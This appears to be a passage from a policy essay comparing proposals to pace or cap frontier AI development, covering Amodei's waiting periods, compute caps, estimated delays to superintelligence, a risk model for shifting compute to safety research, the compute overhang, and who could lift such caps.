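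Unlike a compute cap, a waiting period lets a company train a model of any size, but it slows the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. It expires automatically for each model and starts again with the next, so nobody has to decide when to lift it. However, the rule needs a definition of "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many slightly better models.

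Anthropic will try a 14-day version, which could get longer over time, on its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a wait of about nine months.

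A waiting period can delay superintelligence by more than its own length, because each late model also delays the research it would have accelerated, and these delays add up over several generations. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is no larger because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the delayed one.

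### Why the estimates range from days to years

The longest delays come from measures that restrict research continuously or stop it altogether. Dean and Larsen estimate that their 15% cap on research compute would gain about a year. Scher and colleagues expect a complete American pause to gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company catches up.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What arrives later | Source |
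|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
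| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% research cap | 1 year | Explosive acceleration of AI progress | Dean and Larsen |
| US pause alone | About 6 months | Progress beyond the American frontier | Scher and colleagues |
| US-China halt without global enforcement | A couple of years | Progress beyond the American and Chinese frontier | Scher and colleagues |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The last two figures measure how far ahead the paused countries are, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long the step from today's frontier to superintelligence would take. The others come from models of how quickly AI research speeds up once AI does more of it. Lifland's estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

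The estimates also depend on how much research slows when it has less compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that research speed varies with the square root of compute, so halving the compute cuts the speed by only 29%. Compute also doubles every six months in the model, which helps a slowed laboratory catch up. If the final stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed, it takes

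months = 12 × log2(1 + 1.83 / √r)

where r is the new research share divided by the old one. Halving the share gives 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute did not grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

Dean and Larsen's invented company uses 64% of its compute for research. By the same formula, cutting that share to 15% gives a delay of about nine months, fairly close to their estimate of a year. This is weak confirmation, because Gan takes the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, where Dean and Larsen work.

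The effect of a cap on the size of each training run depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which could use up the safety margin in MIRI's cap in anywhere from 18 months to almost six years. The earlier calculations don't apply to this kind of cap.

### Moving compute to safety research

Safety researchers need compute as well as time. Gan models one laboratory that, at full speed, uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. During the 18 months, the laboratory progresses from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts.

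The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of the risk comes from each month spent with a dangerous system and part from each increase in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

risk per month = (risk from time at this level + risk from new progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development proceeds at full speed, a figure from an AI Futures Project example, and also tries 25%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%, which means treating safety research as quite productive. In the model, half of safety progress needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute.

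The table shows some results for the 75% case. The loss to customers is a percentage of the value of the AI services they would have received during the 18 months.

| Policy | Loss to customers | Longest delay to any capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0% | None | 75% |
| Safety share raised to 14.8% at customers' expense | 11.5% | None | 58% |
| The same loss to customers, with safety work done early | 11.5% | None | 51% |
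| Research cut too, with a larger permitted loss | 34.5% | 2.3 months | 28% |
| Research cut too, with a still larger loss | 69.1% | 5.1 months | 14.5% |

The last two rows assume that customers could not use the compute that capabilities research no longer needs at the end.

Most of the first reductions in risk involve no slowdown. The early version starts by putting more than a third of all compute into safety research and then reduces the share, because knowledge gained early cuts every later risk. In the 25% case, the same approach lowers the risk to 14%.

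Whether customers or capabilities researchers should give up the compute depends partly on what happens afterwards. If customers could use all the compute that research frees at the end, they would lose a lot from slowing research, and Gan finds that taking the compute from customers loses less. This reverses if capabilities research starts with more than 64% of the total compute. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in early 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and some safety work.

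Slowing down can also increase the danger in this model. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, cutting capabilities research would by itself raise the total risk, because people would spend longer with dangerous systems while learning little. Gan says the percentages follow from the chosen assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk. The main calculation assumes that the danger ends once the laboratory reaches the final level of capability, which many advocates of a cap would dispute.

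### What a delay costs

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, the most serious harm from a cap is that more people will die with each year of delay.

How much revenue companies lose depends on the type of rule. A cap on research compute frees chips for customers, and Gan cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. A company might earn more at first, then less later because its better models were delayed. A ban on large training runs could also leave companies with hardware poorly suited to serving customers. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, so it would have to keep paying for chips it could not use well. Scher and colleagues accept that their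 agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI.

Developers outside the rule would gain ground. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland estimates that the proposed wait would delay white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, that delay would use up about three-tenths to five-sixths of the lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. This argument works for a wait of two or three months, but much less well for a unilateral two-year cap.

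### The compute overhang

Critics worry that a cap would store up progress and then release it all at once. Carlsmith lists this among the ways restraint could do harm, because society would not have adapted to the progress that had built up. Suppose a government adopts MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP without its research restrictions, at a time when the largest existing model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and drops the limit after two years:

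1. Factories keep making chips, because people keep using existing models. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the largest possible training run grows almost sevenfold, to 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP.
2. Researchers keep improving their methods on small models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, each operation achieves as much as nine did before.
3. The cap ends, and a company uses all the new chips and methods in one run. That run is worth about 3 × 10^28 FLOP by the old methods, some 60 times the old frontier.
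4. Capability jumps within months, and testers never get to study the models that would normally have come in between.

Without the cap, training compute would have grown fourfold a year and methods would have improved threefold a year, bringing developers to 144 times the old frontier over the same two years. So the cap still leaves AI less capable on that date than it would have been otherwise. The danger is that the last part of the progress arrives suddenly.

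A limit near the frontier, like Aguirre's, would cause a smaller jump when it ended. Developers could use most new methods in large models as they appeared, so they would mainly accumulate chips. Ending a research cap could also cause a sudden jump. A company held to 15% of its compute for research could return to 64%, more than quadrupling its research compute overnight, but it would have to take the chips from paying customers.

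Limits on chip production would keep hardware from piling up and make the cap itself more effective, judging by Gan's figures of 4.1 and 7.5 months. They work only if governments control nearly all the factories, and they would leave fewer chips for running the existing models that advocates promise to protect. They also have to start early, because Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Weaker demand might also limit the buildup, since Gan expects that a laboratory will build less in the long run if it cannot use its freed compute.

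Lifting the cap gradually would address the jump. Going from 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in fourfold increases would take about six steps, and testers could examine the new models after each one. This works if the authority can still enforce the intermediate limits. It fails if a law expires or a major country withdraws, which is when a jump is most likely.

Restrictions on research would slow the build-up of methods, but Carlsmith considers research much harder to monitor than chips, so the methods could accumulate in secret. The restrictions would also have to allow safety research, which sometimes improves capabilities.

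Even a large jump might be safer than steady growth if researchers had used the two years well. Otherwise, the cap would have removed intermediate models they could have learned from. Amodei's case for slowing down relies on how much researchers can learn from current models, which is a reason to prefer slow growth to a long freeze followed by a sudden release.

### Who could lift the cap, and on what evidence

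Plans differ on whether a calendar, a safety test or a rival's behaviour should end the restriction.

| Plan | Who decides | What would loosen it | What would tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | An international agency and the member states | Compelling evidence that superintelligence can be built safely | Better methods |
| Nardo's schedule | Nobody, once states have agreed | The passing of each year | Inventions that save compute |
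| Aguirre's cap | An international agency, with its member states | Something close to a proof of safety | Better methods |
| MIRI's agreement | The United States and China | Solutions to the critical alignment problems | A decision by the same two countries |
| Lifland and colleagues' domestic plan | The US government | Tests of capability, later assessments of risk | The same tests and assessments |
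| Amodei's waiting period | A qualified agency | Each wait ends by itself | The agency lengthens the wait |

Lifland and colleagues would base the rules on different kinds of evidence as the government's skills improved. After a temporary pause, companies would have to devote set shares of their compute to particular uses, perhaps at least 70% to serving customers and 25% to safety research that they must publish. Officials would adjust the shares using a capability index, ideally one that includes some private tests that companies could not train for. Later, independent assessors would enforce a ceiling on risk, for example less than 1% existential risk a month. A steady 1% a month compounds to about 11% in a year and 45% in five years, so this ceiling is less strict than it sounds. Lifland and colleagues also concede that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this stage vulnerable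 to incompetent or malicious officials.

MIRI's agreement leaves the limits to two governments so that they can be changed quickly. The two governments could lower the limits as soon as they learned of a dangerous new method, but they could also raise them for commercial or military reasons, even if every other member objected.

Some caps could end before anyone has shown that AI is safe. In Keep the Future Human's example, the United States may lift its initial pause if other countries refuse to join. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. In both cases the cap is partly an offer to other countries, and the threat to withdraw it gives them a reason to accept. But carrying out the threat would restart the race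 that the cap was meant to prevent.

Carlsmith points out that an institution that stops progress is easier to design than one that approves the next step. Inspectors can enforce a halt by looking for forbidden training. To approve a more capable system, several countries would have to agree that it was safe, which might require sharing algorithms and other secrets with rivals. Countries could postpone that problem while the halt worked, but it would become urgent if the halt began to fail.

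### A cap that never ends or ends too soon

A cap can become permanent if nobody can meet the condition for lifting it. Scher and colleagues accept that their halt could last for decades. People would go without the benefits of better AI during that time. Carlsmith's central worry about international restraint is that it concentrates power and centralises AI development. A longer cap would give the people in charge more time to abuse their position.

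A cap can also end before it does any good. If the United States paused alone and a Chinese company caught up after six months, pressure to resume would be greatest at that point, regardless of what safety researchers had achieved. Barnett also expects society's dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies to make restraint harder over time. Voluntary measures are the easiest to abandon. Anthropic, for example, can end its 14-day waits whenever it likes. This is why Adler told Fortune that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies.

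A national cap seems more likely to end too early than to last too long, because competitors abroad and companies at home would both push to end it. An agreement like MIRI's risks lasting too long. If it worked, it would remove much of the competitive pressure to end it, and the evidence needed to lift it might never emerge.

Governments can lift a cap that has lasted too long, though too late for people who died waiting for a cure. They could not reverse a permanent loss of control over AI. Somebody who thinks such a loss is fairly likely should therefore prefer a cap that stays until governments end it, and somebody who thinks it very unlikely should prefer one that expires unless governments renew it. Miotti's treaty takes the first approach but requires states to review every year whether the cap is still justified.
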